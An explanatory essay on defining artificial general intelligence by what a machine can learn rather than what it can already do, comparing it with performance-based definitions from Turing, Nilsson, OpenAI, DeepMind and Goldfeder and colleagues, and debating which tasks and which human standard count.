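# Defining AGI as the ability to learn any accessible task as well as a human

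## What does it mean to define AGI by what a machine can learn?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence with abilities roughly as broad as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and cannot do another unless engineers rebuild it. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, but the term has no agreed definition, and people who argue about whether AGI is near or already here often mean different things by it.

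Definitions of AGI differ on whether a machine must already be able to do a wide range of tasks or need only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts existing definitions by this difference and by how wide the range of tasks must be. A performance definition is based on what a system can do when tested, with no further learning. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A learnability definition is based on what a system can learn to do, given the chance. In July 2022, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* opened with a definition of this kind, describing AGI as the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can".

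Under the learnability definition, a machine is an AGI if it can learn any task accessible to it as well as a human can. More precisely, for every accessible task, there is some amount of practice after which the machine does at least as well as a human who has learned the task.

### Tasks, practice and learning curves

A task here is any activity in which performers respond to some input and can be compared by a standard that makes one response better than another. Translating a letter and keeping a shop's accounts are both tasks. A task is accessible to a system if the system has the inputs, outputs, feedback and practice needed to learn it. Cycling is not accessible to a program that only reads and writes text, because the program cannot feel a bicycle tilt or turn the handlebars, so its failure to cycle does not count against it. If the same program had cameras and a robot body, that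 failure would count. Anyone applying the definition has to judge access separately from the ability to learn, since otherwise every failure could be blamed on a lack of opportunity.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. It lists several kinds, including forming concepts, learning from reward and punishment, and learning by watching somebody else. The learnability definition concerns how far a machine's performance improves, whichever kind or mix of kinds it uses.

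A learning curve plots that improvement as performance on a task against the amount of experience, time or computing the learner has spent on it. Three features of the curve have names.

- Present capability is where the curve stands today, before the system learns anything more.
- Final performance is the level the curve approaches as practice continues without limit.
- Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials the learner needs to reach a given level.

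Two learners can reach the same final performance but differ enormously in sample efficiency, meaning how many examples they need to get there. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the usual contrast: people often learn a concept from one or a few examples, while a deep learning model, a program that learns by adjusting layers of simulated neurons, may need to train on a thousand photographs of bananas before it can classify them.

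With a little notation the definition becomes exact. Write *P*(*t*, *n*) for the system's performance on task *t* after *n* units of practice, and *H*(*t*) for the performance of a human who has learned *t*. The system is an AGI if:

for every accessible task *t* there is a finite *n* such that *P*(*t*, *m*) ≥ *H*(*t*) whenever *m* ≥ *n*.

Present capability is *P*(*t*, 0), and no minimum for it appears in the condition. Sample efficiency does not appear either. Provided that practice never makes the system worse, nearly everything turns on final performance: the system passes on a task if its curve levels off above the human level, and fails if the curve levels off below. (A curve that creeps towards exactly the human level without ever touching it fails on the letter of the definition, which hardly matters in practice.)

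The order of the quantifiers also matters. Because "for every task" comes before "there is some amount", the amount of practice may differ from task to task. Reversing the order makes the claim stronger, because one fixed amount of practice must then be enough for every task. This makes little difference if the list of tasks is finite, since the largest amount needed for any one task would be enough for all of them. But if the list is infinite, every task could be learnable even though no fixed amount of practice is enough for all of them. Neither version specifies how much practice is needed.

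### A newcomer and a frozen expert

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can't do accounting. Given textbooks, ledgers and someone to correct its mistakes, it would eventually learn to keep accounts as well as a trained accountant. A second system keeps accounts well from the first day but can't learn anything new.

The second system is an extreme case of a frozen model. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A frozen model's parameters no longer change while people use it, so they are the same on Tuesday even if someone corrected the model on Monday. With continual learning, a system instead keeps learning during use and retains what it learns. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents two researchers who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement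 learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward.

If both systems were tested on a set of accounts today, the frozen model would easily beat the newcomer, which would leave the page blank. A performance definition would therefore rate the frozen model higher. The newcomer meets the learnability definition's standard for this task because it will learn to do it as well as the accountant. To qualify as an AGI, it must also be able to learn every other accessible task as well as a human.

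The frozen model also passes on accounting, with *n* equal to zero. But it fails at planning a warehouse's deliveries and at keeping accounts under a tax code that differs from the one it knows. On these tasks its learning curve stays flat below the human level however much it practices, and failing one such task is enough to disqualify it.

A frozen model that already did every accessible task at the human level would, oddly, meet the learnability definition without any practice. So if the tasks and the human standard are the same, any system that meets the performance definition also meets the learnability definition. The reverse does not hold, because the newcomer meets only the learnability definition. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects to definitions of this kind partly because a system with very broad prior training could satisfy them by merely simulating learning.

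How much that objection matters depends on whether the list of tasks includes ones nobody has invented yet, which it probably should. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan observes that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He does not conclude that the children are more intelligent, because humanity has accumulated knowledge and changed what it chooses to learn. If the list of human tasks keeps growing, a machine with a fixed set of skills would have to cover future tasks too, and it is hard to see how it could do that without something we would call learning.

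Actual frozen models are less rigid than the one in the example. Many are capable of in-context learning, which is improvement from material in the model's current input, without any change to its parameters. Someone who pastes the new tax code into the input may get correct accounts for as long as the code stays there. Kriuk asks whether a model counts as learning when it is prompted with fresh material, fine-tuned (given a short round of extra training) or retrained in full. The answer depends on what the definition allows during practice, which somebody has to specify. If engineers must collect new data and retrain the model for each new job, it seems more accurate to say that the engineers and the model together can learn the job. Kriuk bases a definition of narrow AI on this point, calling a system narrow if humans have to make the changes that a new situation requires, however many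 tasks it can do. By that standard, most present language models are narrow, even though they can translate, write code and summarise legal documents.

### In what sense the definition is conservative

The learnability definition requires less than the phrase "general intelligence" may suggest, partly because the machine needs no knowledge at the start. Yudkowsky's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes a machine that can learn a great variety of domains, including "domains it had no inkling of when it was switched on". His model is humans, who drive cars and do algebra although nothing in their evolutionary past resembled either.

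Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used a similar image in an interview that *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to 25 November 2025. According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old" with an enormous capacity for growth but without a full library of knowledge. The learnability definition requires only that a machine can learn as well as a human, not that it is superintelligent. A critical post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, objects that such images don't explain how anyone would build the learner. That objection is fair when applied to a forecast but weaker when applied to a definition, which has to establish what would count as AGI but not how to build it.

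The definition does not require superhuman skill either. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. A machine that learned to play chess as well as a trained human would meet the definition on that task and still lose to those programs. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a much higher goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which must be able to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do.

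The learnability definition excludes tasks of that last kind, because no human has learned them and so there is no *H*(*t*) to match. *General intelligence* gives the example of reversing a strong cryptographic hash, a scrambling of data that is easy to perform and practically impossible to undo. People cannot do this, though they have worked out how to send probes between planets. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail that test, so the paper concludes that they are not general intelligences. Under the learnability definition, a machine can qualify even if it shares every human limit on learning.

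### In what sense it is demanding

The definition requires a machine to be able to learn every accessible task as well as a human. A machine that could learn ten thousand occupations but could never learn to referee a football match, even with full access to the pitch and the rules, would not qualify. Graded schemes can allow for such gaps. For instance, the scale of breadth in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a level for agents that operate across the majority of human cognitive domains, just below the level for agents that cover all of them. The learnability definition has no such lower level. Weakening "any" to "almost any" would allow some gaps, but would require deciding how to count tasks and whether refereeing counts as much as medicine.

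The human standard in this comparison is also more demanding than it looks. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, discusses an "employment test" in which a machine takes a vocational exam for every economically important job. The author doubts that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He thinks many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend an entire lifetime training for each. The learnability definition resembles this imaginary situation, because it compares the machine on each task with a human who has spent years learning that task. No actual person has done that for every task, so one machine must have a range of potential that in practice humans display only as a group.

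However, the definition does not require the machine to have all these skills at once. A system that forgot accounting while learning to drive would still meet the condition for both tasks if it could learn either one to the human level from its starting state. Anyone who wants an AGI to keep what it learns has to add continual learning as a separate requirement.

### What the definition leaves open

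*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that every notion of general learning depends on a choice of tasks. It relies on no-free-lunch results from learning theory, which show that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged over every possible task with equal weight. Whatever an algorithm gains on some tasks, it loses on others. Learning well therefore requires built-in assumptions that suit certain tasks. Restricting the definition to what humans can learn narrows it to tasks that suit one kind of learner, but the boundary of that set is vague, and "accessible" adds a second vague boundary inside it.

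The choice of which human to compare against matters just as much. The post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* points out that people vary hugely, and that a machine able to do anything "a human" can do would need the abilities of Einstein. The post is about what a machine can do, but the same ambiguity affects definitions based on what it can learn. If *H*(*t*) is the level an average adult reaches after ordinary training, the standard is moderate. If it is the best level any human has ever reached, a machine that meets the definition would be more versatile than anyone who has lived, even though the definition doesn't require superhuman performance on any single task.

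The bare definition sets no limit on practice, but some versions do. Kriuk's version of the learning family of definitions includes the condition that the system gets "a reasonable amount of experience", and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a wording that requires a system to acquire new skills "efficiently". Without such a limit, a machine's makers can even use its poor sample efficiency to excuse its failure to learn a task. For example, a specialist might learn to diagnose a disease from the two hundred cases on record. A machine that needs a million cases will never have enough, so its makers could claim that the task was not accessible to it.

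The definition also leaves open what a machine can do now. A machine that meets it can learn any accessible task as well as a human, but when first switched on it may be unable to add up a column of figures.

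## Who has defined AGI this way, and against what alternatives?

Turing described a machine that starts out ignorant and learns from teachers nearly fifty years before the term AGI appeared. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked how anyone could write a program good enough to play. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away.

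Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short and the machine could learn the rest by being taught. Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He had already taught a few things to one simple machine of this kind, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

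Turing also considered which lessons such a machine could take. Without legs, it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that a pupil can learn as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions by some means. This is roughly the idea of an accessible task. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, whereas a definition based only on what a machine can learn sets no limit on practice.

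Turing's criterion was performance in the imitation game, not learning. He proposed education as a way to prepare the machine for the game, which tests what it can do when the interrogator starts asking questions. A program that sixty people had written by hand could also pass, even if it never learned anything.

### Nilsson's educable systems

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, combined learning and performance in a similar way in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He argued that researchers should stop building special-purpose systems and build educable ones that could "learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs" that humans do. These systems would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. This is very close to the learnability definition if the tasks are jobs.

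Nilsson proposed a different test, the employment test, as a replacement for the Turing test. In the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he says AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides listed sample jobs, including housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI's vocational exams were meant to make the test more precise. MIRI notes that he later relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone did so, partly because he thought many current jobs would probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

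Machines could pass the employment test without being educable, since a thousand separate programs, each written for one job, would raise the fraction of jobs machines can do just as much as one system that had learned all thousand. Nilsson knew that special-purpose systems could also lead to automation, since he argued against relying on them. So he recommended educable systems as a way to reach human-level AI, and used the employment test to describe what reaching it would mean.

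### A term for what narrow AI lacks

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology that AI researchers largely overlooked. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of quotations, the term spread after Shane Legg suggested it to his colleague, the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a book title and disliked the existing phrase "strong AI". The timeline attributes to both men a definition of AGI as systems that can, among other things, "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. They contrasted such systems with narrow AI.

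The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed too far in the late 1990s, around the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. They wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative", because it implied that everyone else was doing less meaningful work. She adds that some of that work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

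Learning was important to this contrast because the complaint about Deep Blue concerned what it would take to make the machine do anything else, not how well it played chess. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop, develops this complaint. Its other example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. To apply Watson's technology to insurance or call centres, engineers would have to reprogram much of it and people would have to score relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever they face a new kind of task.

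Adams and colleagues quote Nilsson's passage on educable systems and adopt it as their practical goal. They aim for a system that could "learn, replicate, and possibly exceed" human-level performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities, and they describe the path to it as a child's development from birth to adulthood. Their first listed requirement is that the system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, although it may change its own structure, even dramatically. They also require incremental learning during use, and they assume that the system has limited computing resources and a long, continuous existence. These conditions make their goal more demanding than a definition based on learnability alone, which would allow a machine to forget one job while learning another.

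Yudkowsky, in an entry last updated in February 2017, bases his description of AGI on the difference between humans and other animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. He wants to explain how people can learn a tremendous variety of new domains "within our lifetimes", an ability an AGI would share. His wording is looser than the learnability definition because a tremendous variety of domains is less than every accessible task, but stricter because "within our lifetimes" implies some time limit. He also grants that humans are not perfectly general, because they learn to walk more easily than they learn abstract calculus, even though he considers calculus objectively much easier.

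### Defining AGI by economically valuable work

The main rival definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires better performance than the learnability definition, which only asks for learning "as well as" a human, but it covers fewer tasks, since it requires only "most" valuable work and leaves out hobbies, games and much of ordinary life. It also doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities. A system that engineers had to retrain laboriously for each occupation could still qualify once it did the work, whereas a system that learned brilliantly but had not yet learned an occupation would not.

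A definition of this kind suits people who need to recognise AGI by an observable event. A company that promises to share the benefits of AGI needs a way to tell when those benefits exist. Customers pay for work, so the charter's definition can also serve as a commercial milestone. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks that no intelligence is general, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

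Forecasters had chosen similar wording before the charter. For a 2014 survey of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided the term AGI, which they thought would associate the questionnaire with particular groups and opinions, and chose a definition based on behaviour. It is easier to date the point when machines can do most jobs than the point when a machine becomes able to learn them, which might pass unnoticed.

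But the charter's definition measures the wrong thing for researchers who were unhappy with narrow AI, because a large enough collection of narrow systems might satisfy it. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, says that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

OpenAI has not always kept to its own definition. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. His description omits the economic condition but still defines AGI by what a system can do.

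Some performance definitions include learning as one of the things a system must do. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on how well systems perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under their scheme, a tester can give a system something unfamiliar and score how well it learns. But learning is one task among many, so a system might make up for weak learning with strength elsewhere, depending on how the tester combines the scores.

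### How the popular wording changed

Wikipedia's article on AGI switched from a definition based on learning to one based on performance in the first half of 2024. In July 2022, the article described AGI as the ability to "understand or learn" any intellectual task that a human being can. A copy from February 2024 describes an AGI as something that "could learn to accomplish" any intellectual task that humans or animals can perform, and gives an alternative definition, surpassing humans at most economically valuable tasks. By 17 May 2024, the article's opening described AI that does at least as well as humans on "a wide range of cognitive tasks". The current opening describes AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks.

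The editors changed the verb and also replaced "any intellectual task" with "a wide range of cognitive tasks". The new definition is easier to meet in that a machine doesn't have to handle every task, but it is also harder because potential alone is no longer enough.

A test discussed in the May 2024 article shows the problem with using performance as a stand-in for learning. Goertzel had suggested that a robot would count as an AGI if it could enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as human students and earn a degree. The article notes that language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. Passing an exam is reasonable evidence that a human student learned something during the course, because few students know the answers beforehand. It is much weaker evidence of learning by a model that had already been trained on a large number of textbooks.

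In April 2026, Google Cloud's *What is artificial general intelligence* still used the older wording, "understand or learn any intellectual task". Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* mixes the two approaches, defining AGI by a general, human-level ability to "learn, reason, and apply knowledge". Someone who reads that a company expects AGI within a few years could therefore look up the term and find either meaning.

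### A map with two axes

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, classified these definitions along two axes. One is whether a definition requires a system to do tasks or to learn them. The other is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They mention a possible third axis, whether a system has subjective experience, but leave it out because they see no way to test it.

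The table below sorts the main definitions along the two axes. It adds a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measured intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate.

| Which tasks count | The system can learn them | The system can already do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | A machine that can learn every computable task | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
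| Anything important | Superhuman adaptable intelligence | — |
| Anything humans can do | Wikipedia in July 2022 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Important things humans can do | Nilsson's educable systems | Nilsson's employment test; OpenAI's charter |

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which must learn to exceed humans and not just match them. They measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect it to specialise, and say that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, because a system that concentrates on one task can usually beat one that divides its capacity among many.

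This is less of an objection to the learnability definition than it may seem, because the definition allows learners to specialise. Two identical copies of a learner could learn different things, one about proteins and the other about laundry, as long as either could have learned either task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that their own proposal is close to the idea that human intelligence can specialise in any task. They object mainly to calling such intelligence general.

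### Do the existing definitions fail?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that every existing definition fails at least one of these conditions. Their argument is stronger against some definitions than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues call any definition that covers everything computable infeasible. Besides citing the no-free-lunch results, they argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a serious problem for a machine that must already be good at everything, but a machine that only has to be able to learn whichever task it meets next can use all its energy on that task. Some computable tasks may still need more than any fixed amount of energy, but tasks that humans have learned do not, since human brains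 are finite too. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI avoids the feasibility problem by focusing on adaptation, and a defender of the learnability definition can say the same about that definition.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans are specialised, so a definition based on human abilities contradicts itself if it is presented as describing general intelligence. They fault the definition in OpenAI's charter too, because it covers only economically valuable tasks. But a definition is normally inconsistent when nothing could satisfy all its conditions at once, and neither the charter's definition nor the learnability definition has this problem. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics and reply that a misleading name can lead researchers to aim at imitating humans when they could aim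 higher. That may be a good reason to change the name or choose a more ambitious goal, but it doesn't show that the definitions are inconsistent.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about assessment is better. A broad performance definition needs an ever-growing set of tests, and the charter does not specify how to count or weigh kinds of work. Nilsson's fraction of jobs shows that a rough measure is possible, but someone still has to choose the list of jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues think learning definitions avoid this problem because they come with an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation. But the bare learnability definition does not include speed, so anyone who wants to use that measure has to add it. Testers would still need to choose a sample of tasks, because learning speed can only be measured on particular tasks.

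SAI also has difficulties by these standards. No system can exceed a human who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a literal requirement to exceed humans at every task they can do is impossible to meet. The learnability definition avoids this problem because it only requires the machine to do as well as a human. Testers can rank systems by how fast they learn, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how fast a system must learn to qualify as SAI. Their abstract also limits the human tasks to important ones, while their formal definition includes any task humans can do, and they do not specify what makes a task outside the human range useful enough to count.

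## Which tasks count, and what is "as well as a human"?

The learnability definition compares a machine with a human on accessible tasks, so how hard it is to meet depends on what "accessible" means and which human sets the standard. It can be read so loosely that a program that can only learn chess is an AGI, or so strictly that no person who has ever lived would qualify.

### Four ways a task can be closed to a system

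A system may be unable to learn a task because it has no body or sensors for it, no data to learn from, no feedback on its attempts, or no permission to practise. Suppose someone wants a language model that only reads and writes text to learn to remove an appendix. The model cannot see the patient or hold a scalpel. If engineers connect it to cameras and robotic arms, it may still lack data, because textbooks don't record how hard a surgeon pressed. It may also lack feedback, because some complications appear weeks later, and if the model never receives its patients' outcomes, it can't learn which of its decisions were mistakes. Finally, the hospital may refuse it permission to practise on patients, which human trainees also need but routinely get, under supervision.

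Giving the model a body may require changing its design, whereas giving it data, feedback or permission does not. A model built for text usually needs new components and more training before it can interpret video. The distinction is blurry, though, because a text model could use its existing inputs and outputs to control, slowly and clumsily, a robot that described its surroundings in text and obeyed written commands.

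On a narrow reading, a task is accessible only if the system already has everything it needs to learn it. A system's makers could then excuse almost any failure. If a model never learns surgery, they can say it has no arms. If it translates Basque badly, they can say there was too little Basque text, and if it negotiates badly, that nobody told it how its negotiations turned out. A program that takes in only chess positions and outputs only chess moves has access to just one task, so it meets the definition if it can learn chess as well as a human. Even a brick meets the definition, because it has no accessible tasks to fail.

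On a wide reading, every task an able-bodied person could learn counts, so the text-only model fails because it has no hands. Its makers would have to build a robot. Some researchers would welcome that requirement. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because it covers only "cognitive" tasks and so seems to leave out physical ones such as locomotion. They also cite Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

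Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks take the opposite view. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they argue that intelligence does not require motor ability, and give the example of a man whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The example is a good argument against the wide reading. Someone who can't hold a scalpel will never operate as well as a surgeon, but that doesn't make them bad at learning. Still, leaving out physical tasks would exclude some of the learning that is hardest for machines. LeCun made this point in a podcast interview reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, where he remarked that robots still can't do what any cat can.

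A better approach is to fix the equipment in advance, for example a computer with a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection, and to count every task that a person could learn with it. Testers would then give the machine the same data, feedback and practice that a human learner would get. The chess program and the brick both fail because they can't use the equipment, and the text-only model would be tested on bookkeeping but not on surgery. A machine that passed would be able to learn anything a person can learn at a computer. That would be remarkable, but it is less than "any task", so the machine's makers should state the restriction.

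Permission to do a task should be considered separately from ability, because it depends on other people and not on the machine. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014, later updated) quotes a definition used in expert surveys in 2016 and 2022. The definition excludes any part of a task in which simply being human is an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine would still have to weigh the evidence as well as a human juror, but a court's refusal to seat it would not count against it. Similarly, testers could ask how well a machine would learn to perform surgery if a hospital allowed it to practise. They could find part of the answer with a surgical simulator, without putting patients at risk.

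### Which human sets the standard

The table below shows how the standard for surgery changes with the choice of human.

| The human | What the machine must match in surgery | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult, untrained | Someone who cannot operate at all | Almost any machine passes |
| Median adult, trained | An ordinary person who has been through surgical training | Few ordinary people get this training, so the level is unknown |
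| Trained professional | A typical working surgeon | Surgeons are a highly selected group |
| Best living expert | The best surgeon alive | The machine must match a different champion in every field |
| Any human at all | The worst surgeon or the best | The wording allows both |

The median adult is a sensible standard for things that nearly everyone learns, such as following a recipe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it, defining AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a measurable baseline, the performance of a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education. This works for tests that a volunteer can take in an afternoon, but not for surgery, because the learnability definition compares performance after training, and it isn't practical to spend years training a representative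 sample of adults as surgeons.

The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 compare systems with skilled people instead. According to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a "competent" system surpasses the 50th percentile of skilled human performance, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *From AGI to ASI* equates its own standard with the "competent" level, but the median adult is much worse than the median skilled adult at tasks such as removing an appendix.

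The trained professional seems to me the best comparison for most jobs, because employers and professional bodies already measure how well trained people perform. This standard is higher than an average person could reach. Medical schools, for example, select their students, and many of the people they turn away might never have become competent surgeons.

On the strictest reading, "anything a human can do" requires Einstein's ability in physics, Magnus Carlsen's in chess and the best living surgeon's in surgery. Critics object that such definitions call a standard "human-level" when almost no human meets it, and that people then treat a machine's failure to meet it as evidence that AGI is far away. Asking what a machine can learn doesn't remove the problem, since most people would not have matched Einstein in physics even with his teachers.

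Much of the hope and fear about AGI concerns work that few people can do, such as making scientific discoveries, and a machine that learned only as well as the median adult might never do it. This is a reason to give the higher standard a separate name, as *From AGI to ASI* does by reserving "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for systems that outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

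A machine that is at least as good as a human at every skill will in practice be far better at many of them, as AI Impacts points out. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, therefore prefers the term "human-capable" to "human-level", noting that existing software already multiplies large numbers far better than people. An alternative standard requires a machine only to be competitive with a human overall, so its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. AI Impacts considers this standard hard to define meaningfully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and a microscope might be superhuman if judged by what companies pay for it.

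Whether a machine does a task as well as a human also depends on the standard used to judge it. AI Impacts asks whether AI would be human-level if it replaced all hairdressers with a service that was much cheaper but gave slightly worse haircuts. Under the learnability definition, the machine fails if judged by the quality of the haircut but may pass if judged by what customers prefer to pay for. Testers therefore have to choose the standard before they compare machines with humans.

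### How much time and help the human gets

The human should get a working lifetime to learn each task, because the learnability definition is about the level a learner eventually reaches. After a month's training in surgery or music, people are still beginners, so comparing a machine with them would be easier but wouldn't test for that level. Different people can set the standard for different tasks.

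The length of a human life also limits which tasks count. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy suggests a way to show that people can't learn a particular task: estimate how fast an average person processes the material, then show that even 120 years would not be long enough. The learnability definition excludes such tasks, but it sets no comparable time limit for the machine.

Access to tools can also change the human standard. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. But most adults could do both with a pencil and paper, if writing the number down counts as memorising it. *The Relativity of AGI* lists education, culture and access to tools among the reasons "human" is not a well-defined standard.

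*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would give people and machines the same instructions and access to external tools. That seems fair for pencils, calculators and reference books, but odd for other AI systems. A surgeon or programmer with a very capable AI assistant might perform better than the person or the assistant could alone, and the human standard would rise every time the assistant improved. A comparison meant to measure human learning should exclude such assistants, or at least report results with and without them.

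The human and the machine should both have teachers. People don't work out surgery on their own, so it is fair for a machine to learn it from textbooks and an instructor's corrections.

### Are humans general?

So far the standard has been human ability, regardless of which human is meant. Some researchers object that humans are a poor model of general intelligence because their own intelligence is not general.

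By the strict standard of *Human ≠ AGI*, humans are not general if another agent can learn even one task that they can't. Yampolskiy lists several things that narrow AI programs have done, such as estimating what someone looks like from a voice recording, extracting passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting whether someone smokes from a retinal image. He says that people can't do these things at all without computers and probably couldn't learn to. This is plausible, but he doesn't describe any attempt to train people for years and see how well they do.

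Yampolskiy also borrows a thought experiment from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut the fibres from one eye and inserted a device that reconnected them in a fixed but random order. The same information would reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the device were fitted in infancy, because many of the brain's connections are local. A learning program with no built-in assumptions about which signals are neighbours would do equally well with either arrangement.

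The best evidence in the paper is a passage from Chollet about finding routes through a set of points. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route but much worse at finding the longest, where they do worse than if they had simply gone to the farthest remaining point each time. Someone can understand both tasks equally well and still be much better at one of them, as we would expect if human abilities are specialised.

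Yampolskiy's definition of "general" requires an AGI to have the abilities of every narrow AI, and he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Few people who use the term "AGI" mean anything so strong. If "another agent" in his definition means one that actually exists, then generality also depends on which other agents exist, and a person could stop being general because an engineer had built a new program.

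LeCun reaches a similar conclusion without using this definition. In the podcast interview, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck". A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory to explore much of it. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, add that people can't perceive their own blind spots. They also deny that humanity can specialise in any given task, because there are many tasks humans can't adapt to "at a high level".

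Chess is an awkward example, however, because millions of people have learned to play it. Their final performance is far below a computer's, which matters if generality means reaching the highest possible level. The scrambled optic nerve is a better argument that humans can't learn some tasks at all.

Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that Turing described. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, and was impressed that humans could invent the game, along with science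 and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither. They doubt it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if so, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

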